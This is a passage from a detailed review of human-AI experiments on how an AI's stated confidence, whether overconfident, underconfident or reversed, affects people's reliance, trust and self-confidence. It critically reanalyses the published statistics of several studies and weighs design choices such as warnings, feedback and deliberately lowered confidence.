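In Experiment 2, another 126 people got the help that the first group lacked. Before the practice round, they read a page stating which kind of AI they had. The overconfident AI's page began, "The AI you will collaborate with is overconfident", and then explained the term with an example. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and tick a box to confirm they understood it. During practice, they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. The thirty main photographs again came without feedback.

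Now 74% of participants with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one identified the bias, but the researchers had told them the answer. The practice round can't have added much evidence. Participants saw an AI with an average confidence of 80% get seven out of ten photographs right, and an AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. The survey question therefore mostly measured whether people remembered and believed the warning.

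With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced over-reliance from 41.3% to 31.6% but raised under-reliance from 73.2% to 80.4%. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points without a warning. With the underconfident AI, the gain was 7.0 points with the warning and 6.5 without it, and none of the changes in behaviour was significant. People who used the calibrated AI and were told it was well calibrated gained 12.5 points.

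| AI | Corrected, Experiment 1 | Corrected, Experiment 2 | Given up, Experiment 1 | Given up, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 147 | 174 | 65 | 86 |
| Calibrated | 238 | 241 | 88 | 83 |
| Overconfident | 236 | 173 | 145 | 72 |

With the overconfident AI, the warning halved the number of right answers that people gave up, a reduction of 73. But people also corrected 63 fewer wrong answers, so the net improvement was only 10 answers in 1,260. Warned participants treated the overconfident AI much as they treated the underconfident one, although the two warnings should have had opposite effects.

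Similar trade-offs have appeared elsewhere. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that some attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have backfired or turned over-reliance into under-reliance. If a warning only makes people more reluctant to follow the AI, they will reject correct advice along with incorrect advice. To benefit from the warning, they have to become more selective about which advice they follow.

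The comparison between the two experiments is not fully reliable. The later version of the paper describes Experiment 2 as a separate study that followed the first, while the earlier version describes a single experiment that randomly assigned who got the warning. If the researchers recruited the second sample separately, the two samples may have differed from the start. Before the experiment, participants assigned a biased AI in Experiment 2 viewed AI in general slightly less favourably than their counterparts in Experiment 1 (3.3 against about 3.5 on a five-point scale). But the results with the calibrated AI were almost identical in the two experiments, so a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

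### Why distrust spread to the answers

Li and colleagues attribute the result to an excessive loss of trust. Participants separately rated their trust in the AI's confidence and in its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust in the overconfident AI's confidence fell from 4.9 in Experiment 1 to 4.2 in Experiment 2, which is reasonable because the confidence was wrong. But trust in its answers also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was as accurate as before and participants had just seen its score. Trust in the underconfident AI's answers fell from 5.0 to 4.4. Trust in the calibrated AI's answers hardly changed (5.2 and 5.0), so feedback alone does not seem to reduce trust.

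The results for the underconfident AI are the best evidence for this explanation. A user who understood the warning that the AI was better than its confidence suggested should have followed it more. Participants who received this warning instead trusted the AI's answers less than those who received none, and they didn't adopt significantly more of them.

Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers. Someone who overstates their ability may seem arrogant, while someone who understates it may seem unskilled or unmotivated. Both impressions reduce trust. A more charitable reading is that participants reasoned sensibly from limited evidence. An AI that misjudges its own accuracy might have other flaws, and a practice score of seven out of ten doesn't rule this out. Participants would trust the answers less under either explanation, so the experiment can't show which is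 correct.

A flaw in the warning may also have contributed. The actual bias was 10 points, but the example on the warning page described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Participants who took the example as a guide would have read the overconfident AI's typical 80% as 60%, below their own accuracy of about 65%, and ignored advice worth following. This could explain why under-reliance rose with the overconfident AI even if participants didn't lose trust in its answers. It can't explain the result with the underconfident AI. The example for that AI also had a 20-point gap, so the same mistake would have turned a typical 60% into 80% and led participants to follow the AI too readily.

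Measured distrust accounts for only part of the change in behaviour. In Experiment 2, each one-point drop in trust in the answers went with a rise of about 4.4 percentage points in the under-reliance rate. Trust was 0.6 points lower for the overconfident AI than for the calibrated one, which corresponds to about 2.6 percentage points more under-reliance, but the actual difference was 7.7. Distrust may account for more of that difference than this estimate suggests, because a short survey measures trust imprecisely, which makes the link look weaker than it is. The link is also only a correlation, since people who doubt an AI's answers for some other reason will both report less trust and follow it less.

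The design also can't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback, because everyone in Experiment 2 got both. People might react differently to a warning alone, or to seeing the AI's confident mistakes without an explanation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their predictions, used a design that could separate the two. It randomly assigned people to one of five introductions, which disclosed different amounts about the system's performance and limits, and to one of five sets of examples, which varied in how good the system's predictions were.

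Ten practice photographs are also very few. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learn to correct biased confidence when they get feedback over many decisions. Experiment 2 therefore tests a brief warning at the start, roughly like a notice in an app, and provides little evidence about experienced users.

Li and colleagues still think that such warnings are necessary, though insufficient, because users can't correct for a bias they don't know about. Their data give little practical support for this, since neither warning significantly improved people's results. Whether developers owe users the information anyway is a separate question, which a later section takes up. A better remedy is to make the confidence accurate, which Li and colleagues call the fundamental one. A developer who knows that an AI's confidence is 10 points too high can subtract 10 points before displaying it.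 In this experiment, the subtraction would have given users the calibrated AI, with a gain of about 12 points instead of 8.

### Whether a biased score is worse than none

In the experiment, biased confidence was clearly harmful by the strict standard from the first section, which compares it with accurate confidence. The experiment can't show whether it was harmful by the lenient standard, which compares it with no stated confidence, because every participant saw a confidence score. A designer whose AI is overconfident and hard to recalibrate needs that comparison to decide whether to hide the score.

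All the groups did better with the AI than without it, so biased confidence didn't make the AI useless. They also did better than they would have by always taking the AI's answer, which was right 70% of the time. Doing that would have gained them 4.9 points, while the smallest gain in any group was 6.5. But people who see the AI's answers without any confidence can still keep their own answer when they feel sure and switch when they don't. This might have gained them anything from a little to nearly as much as the group with the calibrated AI gained.

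Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, made the missing comparison between showing and not showing an AI's confidence, but on a different task. Showing it made people more willing to rely on the AI when its confidence was high, so their trust followed the confidence more closely. But it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, which the researchers call "puzzling".

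If calibrated confidence added equally little in the city task, people who saw no score would have gained about 12 points, and showing either biased score would have been worse than showing none. This is a guess, because the value of a confidence score depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and on how much people know that the AI doesn't, and both may differ between the two experiments. Li and colleagues argue against hiding biased confidence because users would lose the benefits of knowing the AI's uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't measure those benefits, and the result from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggests they can be small.

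Higher stakes could change the answer too. Participants were paid to take part, and the only penalty the paper describes for a wrong answer is a short countdown during practice. People with more to lose might make the effort to correct for a bias once they know about it. They might also become more cautious, as Li and colleagues expect in medicine and military work. If caution means sticking with their own judgment, an underconfident AI would do more harm there than it did with the photographs, and so would a warning that reduces trust in the AI's right answers.

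## An experiment with logic puzzles and confidence that points the wrong way

Li and colleagues made an AI's confidence too high or too low on average. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, instead used an AI that was sometimes confident when it was wrong and hesitant when it was right. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence matched its correctness and by 2 points where it didn't. The paper presents this difference as the effect of calibration, but it judges calibration one answer at a time, and calibration can only be measured over many answers. The results are better evidence of how strongly a confidence label sways people.

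### The set-up and the main results

The 184 participants worked online through 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first chose an answer alone and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4. They then saw the puzzle again with an AI's answer and a label showing the AI's confidence as high, medium or low. They could revise their answer and their confidence, and they rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4.

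The AI was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly. That was still much better than people working alone, who got about 26% right in a pilot study.

Fregosi and colleagues call an answer calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 answers, 8 were calibrated, 7 were miscalibrated, and 5 had medium confidence. Every participant saw all 20 answers, so the study compares puzzles rather than groups of people.

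The gain in accuracy from first to final answer was 20 points on the "calibrated" puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones (0 to 4). The other results, with 95% intervals for the two bias measures, were:

| Answers | Perceived usefulness (1–4) | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" | 2.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 0.54 (0.45–0.66) |
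| "Miscalibrated" | 2.09 | 0.25 | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 6.29 (4.98–7.95) |
| High confidence | 2.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 0.53 (0.44–0.65) |
| Medium confidence | 2.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 (0.05–0.12) | 1.44 (1.11–1.86) |
| Low confidence | 1.87 | 0.27 | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 5.96 (4.73–7.51) |

Appropriate reliance is the share of answers on which people used the advice well. An answer counts if the person ends up right although the AI is wrong, or corrects a mistake after correct advice. When the person and the AI are both right, the answer counts only if the person becomes more confident, and when both are wrong, only if the person becomes less confident. Someone who starts out "totally confident" in a right answer can't go any higher on the four-point scale when the AI agrees, so her answer is scored as a failure. The 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that people misused the advice more than half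 the time.

### What the bias measures mean in practice

Automation bias is the paper's measure of over-reliance, and conservatism bias is its measure of under-reliance. The paper describes both as ratios of odds, so it would be natural to read an automation bias of 0.46 as 46 right answers given up for every 100 kept. But the formula is more complicated. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the definition that the puzzle study cites, and Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, use it too. Let $g$ be the number of right first answers that people gave up after wrong advice, $k$ the number they kept, and $N$ the number of all answers in the condition, including those where the AI was right. Then

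$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{g/(N-g)}{k/(N-k)}$$

The formula for conservatism bias has the same form, but $g$ stands for wrong first answers that stayed wrong after correct advice, and $k$ stands for those that people corrected.

Because of $N$, these ratios don't convert directly into shares. The widths of the published intervals depend on the same counts, however, so it is possible to work back to approximate shares:

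| AI's label | Wrong first answers that stayed wrong after right advice | Right first answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 33% |
| Medium | 58% | 9% |
| Low | 82% | 14% |

These are shares of answers, not of people. The counts behind them imply accuracy gains of about 21 points on the "calibrated" puzzles and 2.5 on the "miscalibrated" ones, close to the published 20 and 2, so the reconstruction is probably sound. Reading the ratios as plain odds would have given slightly more extreme figures for the high and low labels, such as 86% instead of 82%.

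### Why a single answer can't be calibrated

An AI is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. Suppose an AI's "high" label means an 80% chance of being right, its "low" label means a 40% chance, and both are exactly accurate. Of 100 answers marked "high", 20 will be wrong, and of 100 marked "low", 40 will be right. The study's rule would class these 60 answers as miscalibrated, although the AI is perfectly calibrated.

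An AI could avoid such answers only by marking every right answer "high" and every wrong one "low", or by hedging with "medium". The first option requires perfect discrimination, which recalibration cannot produce. Discrimination is perfect on the eight "calibrated" puzzles, where every confident answer is right and every hesitant one is wrong (an AUC of 1). On the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles the pattern is fully reversed (an AUC of 0), as with the reversed signal in the first section. The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore comes from comparing a perfect signal with a reversed one, and is weak evidence of what users would gain if a developer recalibrated an overconfident AI.

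This use of the word is common. Blopig's *Confidence in ML models* (2025) notes that some of the literature calls a model "well calibrated" when it gives low scores to its wrong answers and higher scores to its right ones. The studies of witnesses and advisers in the first section used the word in much the same way. Fregosi and colleagues cite the standard definition, which underlies expected calibration error, and then apply it to single answers. They also equate miscalibrated scores with "poor metacognitive sensitivity", a psychologists' term for poor discrimination.

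The confidence labels are also hard to check against the AI's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues chose words over percentages because people read the same percentage differently; 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. But "high" doesn't specify any particular accuracy. If one participant takes it to mean 70% and another 95%, there is no single figure to compare with how often the AI is right.

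### What the labels were worth as a set

Participants used a single AI, not separate calibrated and miscalibrated ones. Its calibration depends on how often it was right under each confidence label, and the paper's statistics fit only one pattern of accuracy across those labels.

Let $a$ be the number of right answers with high confidence. Eight answers are "calibrated", so the other $8-a$ of these are wrong with low confidence. The published results of the significance tests for appropriate reliance can be reproduced only if seven answers had high confidence and eight had low. That makes $7-a$ answers wrong with high confidence and $a$ right with low confidence. Since the AI was right ten times, $10-2a$ of the medium answers are right and $2a-5$ are wrong. Both numbers must be at least 1, because the paper reports both biases for the medium label, so $a$ is 3 or 4. If $a$ were 3, the published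 intervals would mean that at least nine in ten of the participants' first answers were wrong on the puzzles where right advice came with a high or low label. This is hard to reconcile with the pilot study, so $a$ is almost certainly 4.

| Label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Low | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The AUC is 0.53, barely better than chance. If the AI's stated confidence had been accurate, it would have been "about 50%" every time. Participants who relied on the labels got almost no information from them, though they could not have known this in advance.

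### One comparison reported twice

The automation bias figures for "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice are identical, including the interval, and so are the figures for "calibrated" and low-confidence advice. Each pair must match because automation bias depends on what people do after wrong advice. Wrong advice counts as "miscalibrated" when its label is "high" and "calibrated" when its label is "low", so the first pair of figures comes from the same three puzzles and the second pair from the same four.

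Conservatism bias works the same way when the advice is right. Its figures differ slightly (0.54 and 0.53, 6.29 and 5.96) only because $N$ covers eight puzzles in one case and seven in the other. Plain odds would have given identical figures, which is good evidence that the study used the formula with $N$.

The paper concludes that miscalibration and high confidence both increase automation bias. These are the same finding, and it is accurately described as an effect of high confidence, not of miscalibration.

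Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that people sensed the miscalibration without being told about it. One of their reasons is that people so often rejected correct advice that was "miscalibrated". But this advice was labeled low-confidence, so people who rejected it were following the label. Someone who sensed that a low-confidence answer was correct would have accepted it.

Their other reason is that people rated "calibrated" advice as slightly more useful, by 2.21 to 2.09. Part of this gap comes from the mix of labels. People rated confident advice much higher than hesitant advice, and confident answers made up four of the eight "calibrated" puzzles but three of the seven "miscalibrated" ones. That alone would produce a gap of about 0.04. The rest may arise because, as Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explanations considered harmful*, correct advice on a logic test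 is easy to check. People who take a right answer seriously because it is confident can often see that it solves the puzzle, but if they dismiss a hesitant one, they never find out that it would have helped.

### How strongly the label moves people

The study is most useful as evidence of how people respond to a confidence label on a given answer. When the AI was right, people corrected about 62% of their mistakes if the label was "high" and 18% if it was "low". When the AI was wrong, they gave up about 33% of their right answers if the label was "high" and 14% if it was "low".

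Despite the paper's title, the AI's hesitation did more damage here than its overconfidence. On a typical puzzle where the AI was right but hesitant, about 60 more of the 184 participants stayed wrong than would have at the rate for confident advice. On a typical puzzle where it was wrong but confident, only about 13 more gave up a right answer than would have at the rate for hesitant advice. Most participants started with a wrong answer, so they had no right answer to give up. They would have got 50% right by always taking the AI's answer, but they ended a little above 40% by the reconstructed counts. If users were better than the AI, its overconfidence could easily do more damage than its hesitation.

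The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each puzzle always came with the same advice, the same label and the same place in the order. Comparing confident and hesitant right advice therefore also means comparing four puzzles with four others. If the puzzles with hesitant advice were harder to check, people would have rejected more of that advice whatever its label. There is some reason for caution in the results, since the medium label misled people slightly less often than the low label (9% against 14%). That is unexpected from the labels alone, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

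The order of the advice may also matter. The researchers allowed no wrong or "miscalibrated" advice in the first three puzzles, to avoid putting people off the system. Some of the confident right answers therefore came before the AI had given anyone a reason to doubt it. If trust declined later, this would exaggerate the effect of the label on right advice.

The narrow intervals don't reflect these problems. The tests treat the 3,680 answers as independent, which Fregosi and colleagues justify by the very low correlation between responses. That may account for each person answering 20 times, but not for the small number of puzzles. A different set of 20 puzzles could give a gap well outside the published range.

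Even so, a 44-point difference in how often people corrected their mistakes is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with the city experiment, where people also switched more often when the AI was more confident. It seems safe to conclude that labels strongly influence people, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the possible differences in difficulty. They add that they didn't account for people's reasoning ability, experience with AI or attitude to risk. They also note that cultures may read expressions of confidence differently and that logic puzzles may not represent work in medicine, finance or law. They take their results as a warning against deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence, but exaggeration can leave the confidence values in the same order, whereas their labels reversed that order on seven puzzles.

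For future studies, the researchers recommend a random order of questions and "probabilistic calibration". If that means answers with a given label are right at a fixed rate, such as 80% for "high", it would remove the main flaw, because participants would see confident wrong answers as often as a calibrated AI produces them. Different groups could see labels with different rates, and another group could see the advice with no label, a comparison that both this study and the city experiment lack.

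## How people treat an AI after it has been confidently wrong

In the city experiment, people judged the main photographs without learning the right answers, so they couldn't react to the AI's mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues told people after every answer whether the AI had been right. After five confident errors, people were more cautious for the rest of the session and earned 23% less per round than a control group. After five right answers given with low confidence, people earned 19% less than the control group.

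### A betting game over sixty rounds

Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then won or lost the bet. The questions concerned invented facts, such as which painting someone had discovered in a hidden vault in 2020, so participants had little besides the stated confidence to go on. The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but people looked up the answers to win more money.

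The AI was a script. In ordinary rounds it was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The 39 people in the control group saw only ordinary rounds. In rounds 11 to 15, another 30 people saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and 40 others saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Both groups then returned to ordinary rounds.

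The control group bet 7 cents on average, and its judgments were correct 89% of the time. The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average, and its judgments were correct 78% of the time. After round 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per round, compared with 4.2 cents for the group that saw hesitant right answers and 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident errors.

With groups this small, some of the difference could come from who happened to be in which group. The researchers therefore also compared people's later bets with their own earlier ones, using a regression of the form

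$$\text{bet}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\,[t > 15] + \dots$$

This describes the bet in round $t$ as a starting level ($\beta_0$), a steady drift from round to round ($\beta_1$) and a single jump after round 15 ($\beta_2$). The remaining terms account for people's tendency to bet much as they have just bet. The jump was −1.4 cents, whereas it would have been about zero if the five bad answers had made no difference. The paper doesn't report the jump for the control group, which would show how large a jump the method would produce when nothing unusual has happened.

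### What people stopped trusting

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own judgment of whether the AI was right, so someone who thought an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A smaller bet therefore means that participants were less sure they could tell whether the AI was right, which is closer to a loss of trust in its stated confidence than in its answers.

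They had good reason to trust that confidence at first. The rules of the script imply the following pattern in ordinary rounds:

| Stated confidence | Share of rounds | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20–45% | 21% | 0% |
| 45–55% | 26% | 67% |
| 55–85% | 53% | 100% |

The paper calls these rounds calibrated, but in the same loose sense as the logic-puzzle experiment. By the usual definition the AI was underconfident, with an average confidence of 57% and an accuracy of 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) works out at about 27 points, though the paper prints 0.29%, which must mean 0.29, or 29 points. The AI's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96. A participant who judged every answer above 45% confidence to be right and the rest wrong would have been correct 91% of the time, and the control group came very close to that.

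Before the confident errors, no answer with a stated confidence above 55% had been wrong. Even someone who took the stated confidence at face value would have had strong evidence of a fault. If answers with an average confidence of 85% really are right that often, five in a row will all be wrong about once in 13,000 times. Participants also had no way to know that the fault had ended after round 15. Their caution was a sensible response to what they had seen, even though it cost them money.

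A real system with accurate confidence would occasionally be confidently wrong from the start, so its users might find each error less surprising. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much trust users would lose after a few such errors.

### From one bad answer to nine

The researchers repeated the experiment with one, three, seven and nine confident errors, in groups of 27 to 39 people. The table covers round 19 onwards.

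| Confident errors | Average bet, to round 40 | Correct judgments, to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 | Earnings per round | Jump in bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ | – |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ | −0.5¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ | −0.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ | −1.4¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ | −1.2¢ |
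| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ | −0.9¢ |

The jump after a single error is small enough to be due to chance. Bets fell as the number of errors rose to five. Beyond five errors, bets levelled off but earnings kept falling. After five errors, people judged 86% to 90% of the later answers correctly, so the 78% reported for this group probably includes the five misleading rounds.

People can lose money in this game by betting less or by judging worse. If a person bets $b$ cents on average, is correct a share $a$ of the time, and bets the same whether or not she is correct, she earns about

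$$b(2a - 1)$$

cents per round. This comes within 0.3 cents of the published earnings for the groups with no errors, five errors and nine errors. By this estimate, smaller bets explain about 70% of the loss after five errors but only a third of it after nine, when worse judgments explain the rest. People who had seen nine confident errors may have started to treat high confidence as a bad sign, which would have misled them once ordinary rounds resumed. They also had less time to recover, because their last error came just before the rounds in the table, while the group with one error had already had several ordinary rounds.

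The distinction between worse judgments and smaller bets matters outside the game. Worse judgments are harmful anywhere, but someone who bets less is only being careful. The equivalent in daily life might be checking an answer before using it, which takes time but can catch errors.

In the groups with five or more errors, judgments improved after round 40, but bets hardly changed. People relearned how to read the AI's confidence before they were willing to bet more money on it. The whole session lasted only 6.7 minutes on average, so "lasting" distrust here means about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

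Distrust also spread from one topic to another. In two further groups of 31 people, the questions mixed trivia and mathematics, and the confident errors came in only one of the two. Bets on that topic dropped by 0.94 cents and bets on the other by 0.53 cents, so more than half of the effect carried over. If Llama 3 misled a student in college chemistry, where its confidence was far off, the student might also ignore its confidence in biology, where that confidence was almost exactly right.

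### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than hesitant right answers do. Bets did fall more after confident errors, but the people who saw those errors had also seen the AI get more answers wrong. By round 15, it had got about 7 of 15 right for them and about 12 of 15 right for people who saw the hesitant right answers. No group saw five wrong answers with low confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misplaced confidence from the effect of a run of wrong answers.

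Confident errors also cast doubt on more of the later rounds, because they made any confidence above 70% suspect, and about 26% of ordinary rounds were in that range. Correct answers given with low confidence made any confidence below 40% suspect, which covered about 17% of ordinary rounds. This difference alone might explain a small gap in earnings, and the paper reports no test of whether 4.0 and 4.2 cents differ by more than chance.

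*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers randomly varied the topic, whether the answer was right and what accompanied it. About 4,100 participants saw a statement of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

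Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Stated confidence mattered far less. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points with high confidence and by 0.41 with low confidence, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). After allowing for the other factors, whether the answer was right accounted for 46% of the variation in how trust changed, while the level of confidence accounted for 0.4%.

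Warren and colleagues report that trust dropped more when a wrong answer came with high confidence than when a right answer came with low confidence. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of confidence, because trust drops after wrong answers and rises after right ones whatever the label. Comparing reactions to the same answer under different labels isolates that effect better. On that comparison, the published tests imply that high confidence deepened the fall in trust after a wrong answer by roughly 0.2 points and reduced the rise after a right one by roughly 0.05. This asymmetry is small compared with the trust lost by being wrong at all.

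Even those 0.2 points may not be a real penalty. Before people knew the truth, high confidence had made answers seem 0.15 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Trust that started higher could therefore fall further and still end up at the same level.

People expect to react much more strongly than participants did in the experiment. Warren and colleagues asked eight chatbot users how they would feel if a confident answer proved wrong. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Most said a hesitant correct answer would be confusing but acceptable. The experiment may understate the reaction because participants judged a single screenshot of someone else's conversation and had nothing at stake.

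### Distrust depends on feedback

Both experiments told people when the AI was wrong. In everyday use people often don't find out, and then even repeated errors may reduce their trust very little, as with the always-wrong chatbot in the study by Jones and colleagues. In another of their experiments, feedback reduced trust in such a chatbot but didn't eliminate it. The share of people it persuaded when they disagreed with it fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations. On a fifth question, which participants had felt very unsure about, it still persuaded 61%, compared with 95% for a chatbot with a perfect record.

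Trust in these chatbots started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting as the chatbot proved reliable. The fifth question also shows that distrust has less effect when people are unsure of their own answer, which is when they most need to know whether the chatbot is reliable.

### How an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves

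An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgments. *As Confidence Aligns* tested this with 270 people, who used details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and stated their confidence every time. In the stage with the AI, they gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions and its average confidence was 80%, so it was close to calibrated.

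People's average confidence moved towards the AI's 80% when they worked with it (d = 0.42). About 70% of that shift remained in the final stage, when they worked without the AI. The half of participants who were told after each prediction whether they had been right shifted less, and in the final stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Among those who got no feedback, more than three quarters of the shift remained.

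The shift made most people's confidence less accurate. The AI's 80% confidence was accurate for its own answers, but participants were right only 64% of the time. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less sure than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident. Moving towards it helped the 25 who were overconfident and surer than the AI, and a small move towards it also helped the 44 who were underconfident.

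Before working with the AI, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). By the final stage, the correlation had fallen to 0.03, although with 270 people a drop of that size could be due to chance.

Overconfident users may reject good advice. Among participants who saw the AI's prediction and then made the final decision themselves, those with worse-calibrated confidence more often stuck with a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34). They also followed the AI's wrong advice less often (−0.23), and their final decisions were slightly less accurate overall. An AI's high confidence directly makes people follow the AI more, but if it also makes them surer of themselves, it could lead them to reject more correct advice. These findings are only correlations, and people who overrate their own judgment would probably reject advice however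 confident the AI was.

The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone worked with an AI whose average confidence was 80%. The researchers randomly varied the feedback and the AI's role, but not its confidence. Without a group whose AI was, say, 60% confident, it's hard to know whether people moved towards the AI's confidence or just became surer with practice. The researchers argue against the second explanation because some people who started above 80% became less confident. But people who score unusually high on a first measurement tend to score lower on a second one anyway.

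Simply receiving help may raise people's confidence. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events such as a camping trip. The researchers gave a chatbot's suggestions to a randomly chosen group, after removing an important step from each set. This group became more confident in the chatbot and in themselves. Those who relied on the suggestions wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the removed step.

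### Whether an AI should err on the low side

Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should perhaps lean towards low confidence, because people think it worse to follow wrong advice than to ignore right advice. The betting game gives this idea little support, since people ended up 1.2 cents per round worse off than the control group after five confident errors and 1.0 cent worse off after five hesitant right answers.

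Lowering an AI's confidence also creates more hesitant right answers than it removes confident errors, unless most of the answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with high confidence and 90 of them are right. If its designers change the label to "low", they remove 10 confident errors and create 90 hesitant right answers. More generally, if a share $p$ of the answers is right, the change pays only when

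$$\frac{\text{cost of a confident error}}{\text{cost of a hesitant right answer}} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 90 right answers in 100, a confident error would have to cost more than nine times as much as a hesitant right answer. The ratio in the betting game was 1.2, which would justify the change only for answers that are right less than 55% of the time. An AI with accurate confidence wouldn't mark those "high" in the first place. (The calculation assumes that each further bad answer does the same damage, which is only roughly true.)

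Unlike in the game, the stakes in medicine are often asymmetrical. One wrong answer that Warren and colleagues showed people gave the starting dose of the blood-pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Following that answer could be far more than nine times as bad as double-checking a correct one. But a user who knows the stakes can already allow for them by requiring higher confidence before she acts. If the designers have also lowered the AI's stated confidence without telling her, she will be more cautious than she intended.

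The effect on users' self-confidence is a better argument for having an AI understate its confidence, since an AI that sounded less sure might make fewer users overconfident. But the AI in *As Confidence Aligns* already stated its confidence accurately, so its designers would have had to make it misstate its reliability. Feedback reduced users' overconfidence without requiring this.

Low confidence did no visible harm in the betting game's control group. The AI there was 13 points underconfident on average, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and with feedback people soon learned to interpret it. In the other groups, five wrong answers cost people money because the AI gave them higher confidence than most of its right answers. Subtracting ten points from every confidence value would not have prevented this, because the order would have stayed the same.

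## Whether people learn to correct a biased signal

People can learn to interpret a biased AI's confidence within about fifty answers if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Without this feedback, they may keep trusting a chatbot that is wrong every time. The first finding comes mostly from *Learning to Trust*, a March 2026 study by the cognitive scientists ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, and the second from four experiments that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026.

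### Fifty rounds with instant feedback

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for a game of 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether their judgment was correct. Each correct judgment earned them a cent. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat guessing only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

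The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of it, which differed only in the confidence they stated for right and wrong answers.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
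| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

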